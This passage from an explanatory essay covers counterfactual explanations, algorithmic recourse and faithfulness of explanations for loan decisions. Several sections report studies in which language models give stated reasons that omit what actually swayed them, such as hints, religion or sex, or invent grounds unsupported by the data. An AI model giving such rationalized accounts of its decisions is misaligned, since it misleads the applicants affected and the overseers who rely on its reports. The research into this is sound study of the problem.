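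Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered file, and y′ is the target score, 320. The squared term is a penalty for missing the target, λ is the weight on that penalty, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the original and altered files. If λ is very small, the sum is smallest when the file is almost unchanged, so the software keeps raising λ until the altered file scores close enough to 320.

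Training a network means adjusting its internal numbers while the examples stay fixed. The search for a counterfactual adjusts the example instead and leaves the numbers alone, so much the same software can do both. The bank's software uses the network's internal workings to search efficiently, but the applicant never has to look at them.

The result depends heavily on how the bank measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest this formula as a starting point:

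d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k typically varies among applicants. Dividing by it makes a given change count for less for inputs that vary a lot. The formula also favours changing only a few inputs, which shortens the letter.

"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" tests several ways of measuring how far a counterfactual is from a person's actual data. The tests use a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With ordinary straight-line distance, one student's counterfactual raised their grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With a weighted measure, it left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9. For two Black students, the smallest change that produced an average prediction included changing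 their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the changes that would lead to a different result.

### Who picks the change?

Even the weighted measure can produce different results for the same applicant and the same formula. Suppose another lender uses the bank's formula, but its customers' incomes vary more and their debts vary less. The table divides each change the applicant needs by an invented figure for the typical variation among the lender's customers.

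| Change needed | Distance at the bank | Distance at the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio down 7 points | 7 ÷ 14 = 0.5 | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7 |
| Income up 5.6 thousand | 5.6 ÷ 7 = 0.8 | 5.6 ÷ 14 = 0.4 |
| 14 more months at address | 14 ÷ 20 = 0.7 | 14 ÷ 20 = 0.7 |

The bank would tell her about her debts, and the rival about her income. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan object in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that such scales are somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. How much other people's incomes vary has little to do with how hard it would be for her to earn more. They would prefer to measure how much money, effort or time a change would take, but that differs from person to person, and the lender doesn't know it.

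A lender could try to find out what is best for a loan applicant by collecting information about her health, her family and her plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would invade her privacy in order to respect her choices. If the lender doesn't ask, it has to guess, and it may guess in its own favour. A bank that sells debt consolidation loans, for instance, has an interest in telling her about her debt ratio. A lender can also choose which loan the explanation is about. The smallest change might qualify her only for a high-interest loan, and she may never learn what it would take to get a cheaper one.

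Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals so that they can choose. This seems the best answer to the problem of many equally good changes, and with only three inputs the bank has little excuse not to list them all. Barocas and colleagues reply that enough counterfactuals would reveal the model, so lenders will resist providing them. Three are enough to reveal the loan formula. If she knows all three changes, her score and the cut-off, she can divide the gap of 28 by each change to recover the weights 4, 5 and 2. A few counterfactuals would reveal far less about a large network.

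A list of counterfactuals may still leave out what counted most against someone. Suppose another applicant earns 60 thousand, has a debt ratio of 85 percent and has lived at his address for 20 months. He scores 300 + 300 − 340 + 40 = 300. The bank could truthfully tell him that he would have got the loan with an income of 64 thousand. But he already earns 20 thousand more than the average applicant, and an attribution that used the average applicant as its baseline would show his income adding 100 points and his debts taking off 220. If he reads only the counterfactual, he will probably conclude that the bank thinks he earns too little.

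Barocas and colleagues distinguish counterfactuals from the principal reasons in an American notice by their purpose. Principal reasons are meant to show what dominated the decision, so they may have to include things the applicant can't change. Counterfactuals are meant to help people get a better result, so lenders have grounds to leave those things out. An applicant might then believe that the outcome was under her control when it depended largely on her age.

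### The file and the world

A counterfactual explanation, as Wachter and colleagues define it, assumes that "all other variables had remained constant". A bank can keep them constant when it edits an applicant's file, but when the applicant changes something in her life, other variables often change too.

Suppose the debt ratio is her yearly debt payments divided by her income. She pays 14.4 thousand a year, which is 45 percent of 32 thousand. If her income rises to 34.8 thousand, the same payments are 41.4 percent of it, and her score is 300 + 174 − 165.5 + 12 = 320.5. She needs a raise of about 2.8 thousand, half the raise the bank told her she needed.

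The income she needs also depends on how she gets it. If she has to move house for a better-paid job, her months at the address drop to zero, and she needs 36 thousand instead of 34.8 thousand, since 300 + 180 − 160 + 0 = 320. If she stays and gets a raise in six months, she will have 12 months at her address and need only about 33.6 thousand. Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem with income and length of employment. Changing jobs may raise an applicant's income but resets the time in the job, while waiting for a raise increases both. They add that inputs nobody mentioned can unexpectedly hurt people's chances. For example, an applicant who has heard only about her income has no reason to think that moving house could lead to a refusal.

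The figure of 37.6 thousand is still correct for the formula, and it is the right figure for someone looking for mistakes. Wachter and colleagues admit that treating the inputs as independent is naive, but they point out that people also use counterfactuals for this purpose. If a clerk typed 32 instead of 37.6 and took the debt ratio from a separate document, correcting the income would leave the ratio unchanged. Wachter and colleagues also doubt that lenders could build accurate causal models and explain them to the public.

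For advice, however, the bank needs at least a rough causal model. Researchers reserve the term *recourse* for changes that a person can make. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) defines it as a feasible counterfactual that stays close to the person's present situation and changes few things. A feasible counterfactual leaves fixed characteristics alone, changes others only in possible directions, and respects known causal links. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, further distinguish people's actions from the effects of those actions. Someone can increase their savings directly, by selling possessions, or their savings may grow because their salary did. A plain counterfactual shows only that the savings figure should be higher.

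### How many people could follow the advice?

Budde and colleagues tested how often recourse exists. They used artificial loan records, modelled on German credit data, in which they knew every causal link. The inputs open to change were income, savings, and the size and length of the loan. They then simulated people who could change only some of these and searched for advice that would reverse the refusal and leave the person with a realistic profile, meaning one at least as typical of the data as their current profile.

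The search succeeded for 95.9 percent of people who could change all four inputs, 79.6 percent of those who could change three, 53.9 percent of those who could change two, and 22 percent of those who could change one. A faster method based on neural networks found a change that would reverse the decision for 83.6 percent of the people with one changeable input, but the resulting profiles were realistic for only about a quarter of people. These figures show how quickly the options can shrink for someone who can't easily earn or save more, but they don't show how many real applicants have no options, because the restrictions were simulated.

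Some people can take no feasible action that would change a model's prediction about them. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) warns that these "fixed predictions" can shut people out of credit and jobs, and develops a way to check whole groups of possible applicants for them at once. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) had proposed that lenders test for fixed predictions before they deploy a model. That seems more useful than discovering them one refusal at a time, because the lender can still change the model. An applicant who can do nothing to qualify should also be told so, since it gives her a reason to contest the rule or try another lender.

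### When the bank retrains its model

Advice can also go out of date. Suppose the applicant sells her car, pays off some debt within days and lowers her ratio to exactly 38 percent. If the bank has meanwhile retrained its model and the new formula starts from 299 points instead of 300, she scores 319, and the bank refuses her again.

She is vulnerable because the smallest sufficient change puts her exactly on the model's decision boundary. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often this matters. They trained neural networks on four datasets, including one on home equity credit, and generated counterfactuals with eight methods. They then checked whether each counterfactual still worked after eight kinds of change to the network, such as retraining it on a resample of the same data or changing its architecture.

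On the credit data, counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method still worked in only 52.1 percent of cases on average after the networks were altered. Yet the altered networks mostly agreed with the originals. Retraining on resampled data changed more predictions than any other kind of alteration, but only 4.9 percent of them across the four datasets. *ElliCE* (2026) likewise starts from the observation that a counterfactual valid for one model can fail under another that fits the data almost equally well.

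The most robust method that Kostrzewa and Zięba tested survived practically every alteration on the credit data, but it required two to three times as much change from people. Another method required slightly less change than Wachter and colleagues' and still survived 94.7 percent of the time. On a breast cancer dataset, though, the same method survived only 58.5 percent of the time, so a lender would have to test a method on its own models before relying on it.

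People's circumstances change, and so do models. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) found in simulations that advice becomes less reliable over time, even if the causal links are known and never change, because chance events keep altering people's situations.

### When the advice itself changes the data

If many people follow the same advice, it can stop working. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary company whose hiring model has learned that good programmers are often active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Rejected applicants are told to be more active, so they install tools that post something every day. When the company retrains the model, activity no longer predicts skill, and the model stops rewarding it. A master's degree in software engineering would probably keep its value, because people learn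 something by earning one.

They compare counterfactual explanations with two kinds of advice about what to do:

- Causal recourse gives the least costly action after which the model will probably accept them, allowing for the action's side effects.
- Improvement-focused recourse gives the least costly action after which the person will probably be qualified.

In one experiment, based on college admissions data, König and colleagues retrained the model after applicants had acted on the advice. The acceptance rate then fell by nearly 80 percent among applicants who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse, but it didn't fall among those who had followed improvement-focused recourse. The researchers had deliberately made it easier to change a sign of ability than a cause of it. The result therefore shows how badly the first two kinds of advice can fail, but we can't infer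 from it how often that happens.

In the loan example, paying off debt leaves the applicant with more money for repayments, so this advice should stay fairly reliable. Advice to stay longer at one address is more doubtful. If time at an address predicts repayment only because settled people tend to be reliable, and thousands of refused applicants stay put just to qualify, it will predict repayment less well, and the next model may give fewer points for it. To give improvement-focused advice, the bank has to know whether staying put helps anybody repay. A bank that knows this has part of a justifying reason for its rule.

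### Who should bear the risk?

Advice that includes a safety margin protects applicants from later changes in the model, but it has social drawbacks. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) ran 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets. Advice that was more likely to survive retraining generally moved people towards profiles where approvals were common, which tend to reflect how the majority lives. It also tended to widen the gap between demographic groups on a measure combining how often people are refused and how much they must change. In hiring, such advice might favour a formal degree over equally good self-teaching.

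Ganesh and colleagues regard recourse as an implicit contract and think the lender should share the burden of keeping it. When a bank retrains, it can usually produce many models that are about equally accurate, and it could choose the one under which the most past advice remains valid. If each new model independently has a probability p of accepting a particular applicant who followed the advice she was given, the chance that at least one of k models will accept her is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is one half, ten models give a 99.9 percent chance.

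That figure is for one applicant, but the bank has to use a single model for everyone, and a model that keeps her advice valid may invalidate someone else's. In the experiments, choosing the best of ten models kept more of the advice valid, and choosing the best of a hundred kept even more, though some applicants' advice still became invalid. The gains were largest where about half of the advice would otherwise have stayed valid.

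A simpler remedy for them is the one Wachter and colleagues suggested in 2017. The bank could commit by contract to lend to the applicant if she meets the stated terms within a set period, or it could judge her by the old model when she returns. Barocas and colleagues are unsure whether this is the right approach, but they accept that counterfactuals may not serve their purpose without some such guarantee. The bank would occasionally have to lend to someone its new model rates as a poor risk. That seems fair, since the applicant may have spent a year acting on the advice, and the bank can limit its exposure by setting a deadline.

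### No reasons needed

A philosopher writing for Stuff, a technology site, objects that counterfactuals don't explain decisions. Suppose a bank runs altered versions of an applicant's file through its system and finds that she would have got the loan with a higher income. On this view, the bank has learned only that income is correlated with the system's score, whereas an explanation has to identify a cause.

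The objection is too strong as a claim about the model. If the bank changes one entry, keeps the others fixed and gets a different result, it has shown by experiment that the entry made a difference. Taylor's usual test for a factor is much the same. But the objection is right about the world outside the file. The bank hasn't shown what would happen if Sara earned more, or that people with her income fail to repay.

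The experiment works whether or not anything in the model is about Sara. Searle and Dennett could disagree about whether a network's states have content and still agree that a debt ratio of 38 percent would have changed the result. Counterfactuals appeal to lawmakers and courts because a bank can supply them without anyone settling whether its software thinks anything. The Court of Justice suggested this form of explanation in CK's case.

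For the same reason, a counterfactual doesn't reveal motivating reasons even where they exist. The loan officer who disliked an applicant's accent might have lent to her if she had spoken differently, but that doesn't make her accent his motivating reason for refusing.

A counterfactual also doesn't show whether the rule is a good one. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals may not be enough when people need to understand the rationale for a decision, and that they don't provide the statistical evidence needed to judge whether a system is fair. Suppose the bank's formula also took 30 points off anyone born on an odd-numbered day. An applicant who lost those points and fell short by 28 could learn that she would have got the loan if she had been born a day later. She would see that the rule was absurd, but only because she already knows that birthdays have nothing to do with repaying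 loans. If she learned instead that 20 months at her address would have been enough, she wouldn't know whether time at an address has anything to do with repaying loans, so she couldn't judge the rule.

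## When is a written explanation only a rationalization?

Before the bank can send the applicant an attribution or a counterfactual, someone has to put the figures into sentences. A fluent writer can also produce a convincing letter without looking at the figures at all. Suppose the bank has two drafts. The first reads:

> We have refused your application mainly because your debt payments take up 45 percent of your income, compared with 30 percent for our average applicant. You have also lived at your address for only 6 months, compared with an average of 30 months, and your income of 32 thousand is below the average of 40 thousand.

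The second reads:

> We have refused your application mainly because your debt payments take up 45 percent of your income, compared with 30 percent for our average applicant. Your income of 32,000 is also below the average of 40,000, which leaves you little room for further repayments.

Every figure in both drafts is correct, and the second sounds at least as sensible as the first. But the second draft leaves out the address, which lowered the applicant's score by 48 points, more than her income did. Someone with her income and debts and an average stay of 30 months would have scored 340 and got the loan, so the grounds in the second draft don't account for the refusal.

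*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation *incomplete* if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and *unsound* if it cites one that did not influence it. The second draft is incomplete, and a letter that cited unstable employment would be unsound.

A *rationalized narrative* is a fluent account written in the language of reasons but not derived from what produced the output. Even the first draft could be one, if its writer saw only the file and the refusal and guessed that lenders care about debts, settled addresses and income. The bank could test this by deleting the address term from the formula, which would change the applicant's score to 280 but still lead to a refusal. If the writer would then drop the address from the letter because the calculation no longer uses it, the letter is a report. A writer who was guessing would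 still mention the address.

### Putting another model's figures into words

If a separate model does the scoring and a language model only writes the letter, the bank can check the letter against a table of attributions. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, did this with data on credit, employment and education. They trained a scoring model on each of four datasets, took 100 people it had rated badly, and calculated SHAP values for them. Each of five language models then received each person's file, the typical figures for accepted people and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, and wrote an explanation addressed to that person. Another language model extracted the claims in each explanation so the researchers could compare them with the table.

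Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the direction of an input's effect correctly 98.6 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 94.4 percent of the time. Two small models, Ministral 14B and GPT-4o mini, did so only 76.2 and 71.2 percent of the time. In 86 percent of the direction errors, the explanation listed something that had helped the person as a reason for the bad result. In the German credit data, for example, a "critical" credit history often counted, counterintuitively, in an applicant's favour, and GPT-4o mini never described this effect correctly.

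Some of the models also made up grounds for the verdict when the table contained none. For a third of the students, all three inputs pointed towards passing the year. Two models presented these strengths as risks, and students who had never failed a class read that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini told employees with outside job offers that they had received few such offers. These explanations follow from the verdict rather than the table, so they are rationalized narratives even though the model had the table.

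In the employment data, GPT-4o mini also made more errors for women than for men. It correctly stated whether the most important input had raised or lowered the score for 70 percent of men but only 37 percent of women. It regularly described one to five years of work experience as a weakness when the scoring model had counted it as a strength, and a larger share of the women had that much experience.

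A bank can reduce such errors by checking each draft. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one component extracts the rank, direction and value that a draft gives each input and compares them with the SHAP table. Another component sends corrections back to the writer. This should catch a letter that ranks income above the address. It might miss the clause about "little room for further repayments", which contains no rank or figure. That clause is a theory about why income matters and corresponds to nothing in the formula. If the bank holds that theory and has evidence for it, the letter should present it as the bank's justifying reason.

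A letter that matches its SHAP table perfectly can still misrepresent the model. *How good is my story?* (2024) accepts that a narrative faithful to its SHAP table is faithful to the model only if the table is too. The letter also depends on the baseline chosen for the table.

### A model that explains its own verdict

If the bank's language model reads the file, refuses the loan and states its grounds, there is no table to check them against. The grounds might reflect what produced the decision, or they might be what any well-read person would write about a refused loan. Researchers can test this by changing the file and checking whether the decision changes as the stated grounds would predict.

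Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for features that change a model's verdict without appearing among its stated grounds. They had seven models released in 2025 decide 2,500 invented loan applications, along with hiring and university admissions cases. Another language model suggested features that might matter and wrote two versions of each application, one emphasising the feature and one playing it down. When the two versions led to different verdicts, the researchers checked whether the model had cited the feature as a ground. They called a feature's influence unstated if the model cited the feature in at most 30 percent of those cases.

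Five of the seven models approved women's loan applications about two percentage points more often than men's, without citing sex as a reason. Google's two Gemma models favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured applicants from minority religions by 3.7 points, and cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where religion had changed the verdict.

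One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the refusal, but wrote in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Anyone who saw only the refusal would probably find it well reasoned, since the ratio was in the file. But the ratio was the same in both files, so it can't explain why the decisions differed.

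These effects are small, and the confidence intervals for a third of the influences found across all three tasks include zero. The two versions of an application may also differ in more than the intended feature, although a quality check removed 42 percent of the proposed features for problems like this. The test can be too lenient because a factor counts as mentioned even when the model dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the loan. The background then could not count as an unstated influence, even if it had changed the verdict.

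Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, got more encouraging results from a different test. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a similar case that differed in one or two features, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the observers' error the explanation removed:

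gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if observers are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the gain is 6/20, or 30 percent. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is good evidence that self-explanations are partly reports. If they contained only what any competent writer would say about the case, it shouldn't matter which model wrote them.

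But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five observers. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

The two studies are compatible. An influence that changes a few verdicts in a hundred hardly affects how well explanations predict behaviour on average, but the people whose verdicts it changed won't find it mentioned in their letters. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can also give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input, so a single run of such a test proves little. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision.

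### Planted hints and mental arithmetic

Researchers first found this gap by planting hints. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always (A), or added a remark that the user favoured a particular answer. These hints lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percent. The models wrote step-by-step arguments for their wrong answers, and only one of the 426 the researchers read mentioned the hint.

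Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on *reasoning models*, which write out many steps before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent of the time. The final answer may reveal even less than the steps before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword count in which 87.5 percent of the preliminary reasoning acknowledged the hints, compared with 28.6 percent of the answers. A refusal letter would normally contain only the answer, so a bank that uses such a model should keep the preliminary reasoning as well.

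*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A student who overhears the answer to a problem may then find a real proof, and can honestly present it without mentioning what they overheard. This defence works less well for loans, because the weight given to a debt ratio is a matter of judgement, while a proof is valid however the student came to look for it. If the applicant's religion sways that judgement, an explanation that mentions only the ratio omits the factor that changed the decision.

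Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic also compared a model's account of its own work with its internal steps. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found one internal path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. But when they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one. Most human writing about addition would suggest that explanation. The mistaken account does no harm here because anyone can check the sum, but a refused applicant can't check a verdict in the same way.

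### Training a model to report its weights

Training can make models describe their own decisions more accurately. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini new preferences. The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of choice, such as between flats, and randomly chose how much weight each character gave to five attributes. One character might strongly prefer low ceilings. The researchers then trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without including these weights in the training data.

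The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute when choosing for a character, and compared the answers with the weights their choices revealed. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The original models, which hadn't trained on the choices, scored close to zero, so general knowledge of what people like can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because they made the choices and reported the weights in separate sessions.

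After the models were trained further on examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters whose weights were not in those examples. Reports about preferences the researchers had not instilled also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training a model to prefer low ceilings may also train it to report that preference. In a refusal letter, the accuracy of the stated weights matters more than how the model arrived at them. A correlation of 0.74 leaves nearly half of the variation in the reported weights unexplained, which is too much for a letter that has to name the principal reasons. To check the reports, the bank would have to measure the weights from the model's decisions, and it could then put the measured weights in the letter instead.

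### An employee defends the score

Many applicants will hear the explanation from an employee. Suppose a loan officer sees a score of 292, looks through the file and tells the applicant that her debts are too high for her income. If he checked how the formula produced the score, he is reporting what he found. If he only searched the file for anything that could justify a low score, his explanation is a rationalization, even though no language model was involved.

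Psychologists have long known that people rationalize even their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned the stockings' position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

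Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues discovered *choice blindness* in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Sometimes they secretly handed over the other photograph instead. People noticed only about a quarter of these switches. When they didn't notice, they defended a choice they hadn't made, and some praised details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

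In Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005), participants assessed a man or a woman for the job of police chief. They rated education as more important for the job when a male candidate was well educated than when he wasn't, but they didn't adjust the criteria this way for a woman. Each evaluator could give a respectable reason for preferring the man, and probably believed it.

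Other evidence is more favorable to people's accounts of their own choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose 100 times between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, and then to say how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between the weights people reported and those inferred from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Other people who had seen all of someone's choices were less accurate about that person's weights, which suggests that the choosers had some direct knowledge of how they had decided.

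These results conflict less than they seem to, because Morris and colleagues gave people a list of attributes to consider, whereas no shopper would have thought to consider the stockings' position. Similarly, research has found that language models can learn to report the weights they give to listed attributes but often leave out influences that nobody would give as a reason for the decision. If this pattern holds, both officers and models will be least reliable in reporting the influences that a refused applicant has most reason to worry about, such as an accent or a religion.

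### A double standard?

If officers rationalize too, it may seem unfair to demand more of software. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that many proposals for explainable AI hold software to a higher standard than people. They quote a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-groomed applicant than an unshaven one. They also note that a judge may decide which outcome is fair and then look for a precedent to support it. Yet people accept a judge's ordinary reasons, usually a few sentences about which considerations mattered most.

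Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation and object only to demands for a model's inner workings. They think it should be enough to disclose how the software weighed the main factors. By this standard, the first draft is a good explanation, which seems right. But the standard doesn't help tell the first draft from the second, because both give reasons of the ordinary kind.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that people are opaque in familiar ways. Their hidden processes evolved slowly and are much the same from one person to the next, whereas AI systems differ widely and change fast. An applicant can guess that an officer might dislike her accent, but she has no idea which of a network's hundreds of inputs might count against her, and whatever she learns may be out of date once the bank retrains the network. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic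 and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, for two kinds of situation.

A better argument for asking more of software is that it can be tested in ways that people can't. Zerilli and colleagues accept that a higher standard would probably be justified if machines could do much better than people, but add that nobody had argued that machines have a greater potential for transparency. The experiments on language models now give grounds for that argument, because researchers can rerun a model with one influence changed and can't do the same with an officer. The bank can therefore discover that its model's explanations leave out religion, even if neither the model's output nor an officer would reveal it. It seems reasonable to require this check for software.

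### Holding someone to a reason

In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that giving a reason commits a person, at least provisionally, to deciding other cases it covers the same way, because a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. Suppose the officer tells the applicant that she hasn't lived at her address long enough, and she replies that she only moved across the street. He then has to withdraw the reason, explain why such a move still counts, or admit that something else worried him. If he lends to someone with an equally short stay the next day, he has to explain the difference.

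Committing a loan officer to his stated reason can be valuable even if the reason was a rationalization when he gave it. An officer who refused an applicant because of her accent and blamed her address now has to apply the address rule to applicants whose accents he likes. Uhlmann and Cohen found that commitment works even better in advance. When evaluators had to settle the criteria for police chief before they learned the candidate's sex, they no longer discriminated. Commitment afterward does much less for the person already refused. An employer who drops a stated reason risks a finding of pretext, but few refused borrowers can compare their file with anyone else's.

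Zerilli and colleagues consider a related objection, that software can't be punished for its mistakes. They answer that people need the threat of punishment because they can act on bad motives, which machines don't have. This is a fair answer about punishment, but the models that wrote to successful students about past difficulties produced false statements without needing a bad motive, and someone still has to answer for the letter.

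A language model can answer the applicant's questions, perhaps more patiently than the officer, but it is much harder to hold to what it wrote. When it reads the next file, its earlier reason has no effect unless somebody has put it into the model's instructions or training. GPT-5.2 gave its principle about active measures in one run and broke it in another, and nothing connected the two runs. A model might also drop a sound reason as soon as the applicant objects, because models tend to agree with the person they are dealing with. Whether or not a language model has beliefs, it doesn't yet have the kind of continuing record that would let an applicant object that it told someone else the opposite last week.

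The bank can keep such a record. It can store every reason its letters give, run altered copies of each file through the model before it sends the letter, and investigate when two similar applicants get different results that their letters don't explain. It could also settle its criteria before the model processes any applications, as the evaluators did. If the model's decisions keep departing from those criteria, the bank can stop using it.

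Courts can hold an organisation to what its software wrote. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. By contrast, the Australian court in Pintarich's case let the tax office disown a letter that no official had read. If courts treated refusal letters the same way, a bank could escape the commitments in its letters by making sure that no employee read the letters before they were sent.

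Suppose instead that a court held the bank to the second draft. The letter lists only the applicant's debts and income as reasons for the refusal. If nothing else had counted against her, she would have scored 340, so the bank would have to give her the loan.

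## Which explanation helps the person affected to do what?

Few refused applicants will go to court over the wording of a letter. Someone who asks the bank for an explanation usually has a more practical aim. She may want to:

- find an error in her data
- contest the decision
- get a better outcome next time
- judge whether the bank treated her fairly

The table rates the three kinds of explanation, and the bank's justifying reasons for its rule, on each aim. The ratings depend on the attribution and the counterfactual being faithful, but nobody can assume that a narrative is faithful.

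| Aim | Attribution | Counterfactual | Narrative | Justification of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an error | good if it includes her figures | good for the inputs it mentions | unreliable | no help |
| Contest the decision | helps her dispute the facts | helps her dispute the facts | commits the bank to a ground | needed to dispute the rule |
| Do better next time | poor | best, if the bank honours it | popular but untested | hints at which changes will keep counting |
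| Judge fairness | exposes open use of sex or race, but not proxies | much the same | can hide the real cause | needed, along with figures for whole groups |

### Errors and objections

Suppose a clerk typed the applicant's debt ratio as 45 percent instead of 35. With the right figure, the applicant would have scored 300 + 160 − 140 + 12 = 332 and got the loan. If the bank's letter just lists "debt ratio", she will probably assume that the bank thinks 35 percent is too high. If the letter says "debt ratio: 45 percent", she can see the mistake.

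A counterfactual can expose the same mistake without stating the figure. If the bank writes that a ratio of 38 percent would have been enough, she knows something is wrong, because hers is already lower. But if the bank mentions only the income that would have been enough, she has no reason to check her debts. A copy of the whole file would be safer than either letter. If the file has hundreds of entries, an attribution would still help her decide which to check first.

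In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the GDPR requires, experts who assessed explanations also saw this use for counterfactuals. One wrote that "the consumer is empowered to verify that their data are entered correctly". Another thought that a customer would be happy to learn how to improve her creditworthiness, but that the explanation didn't help anyone assess the risk of discrimination.

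Correcting a figure is the easiest way to contest a decision. An applicant whose figures are all correct has to challenge the rule instead, so she needs to know why the bank has it. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that people can contest a system only if they get an explanation of both the outcome and the reasons for developing and deploying the system. The legal scholars Edwards and Veale (2017), cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, made the related point that even an accurate attribution isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object.

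Narratives deserve some credit here because a stated reason commits the bank, even if it began as a guess. The applicant can hold the bank to that reason only if someone with power over the bank is willing to listen.

### Doing better next time

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested how much a list of factors helps refused applicants qualify next time. They trained models on three public sets of consumer credit data and listed up to four factors for each refused person, as American lenders do. They then tried every feasible change to one factor at a time, which excluded changes such as getting younger. For a simple model of home equity credit, 77 percent of the lists made with SHAP and 93 percent of those made with LIME contained no single factor that the person could have changed to get approved.

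Flaws in the tools account for only some of the failures. Just 41 percent of the refused people could have qualified by changing a single factor, so even a perfect list would have failed this test for the other 59 percent. Another 37 percent needed to change two or more factors together, and their lists may sometimes have included the right ones. The remaining 22 percent couldn't have qualified whatever they did. SHAP named a useful factor for 23 percent of the refused people, when the most it could have reached was 41 percent.

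Cheon and colleagues propose ranking factors by a *responsiveness score* instead:

responsiveness of a factor = feasible changes to it that lead to approval ÷ all feasible changes to it

Suppose the bank considers stays of up to 60 months. The applicant has lived at her address for 6 months, so 54 longer stays are possible, from 7 months to 60. She would qualify with any of the 41 stays of 20 months or more, so the score is 41 ÷ 54, or about 0.76. This suggests that staying at her address is a promising plan. But if the bank considered stays of up to ten years, the score would rise to 0.89, although nothing about her had changed. She also can't tell from the score that she needs 20 months.

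That missing number can matter a great deal. Using a more complex model, Cheon and colleagues found one applicant who was using 99 percent of their available credit and would have been approved at 66 percent, but not at 55. Another, who earned 4,100 a month, could have qualified through income only by earning at least 581 less. With a list that said only "credit use" and "income", the first applicant would not have known how much to reduce their credit use, and the second would have tried to earn more. Counterfactuals are better for this purpose because they include the figures.

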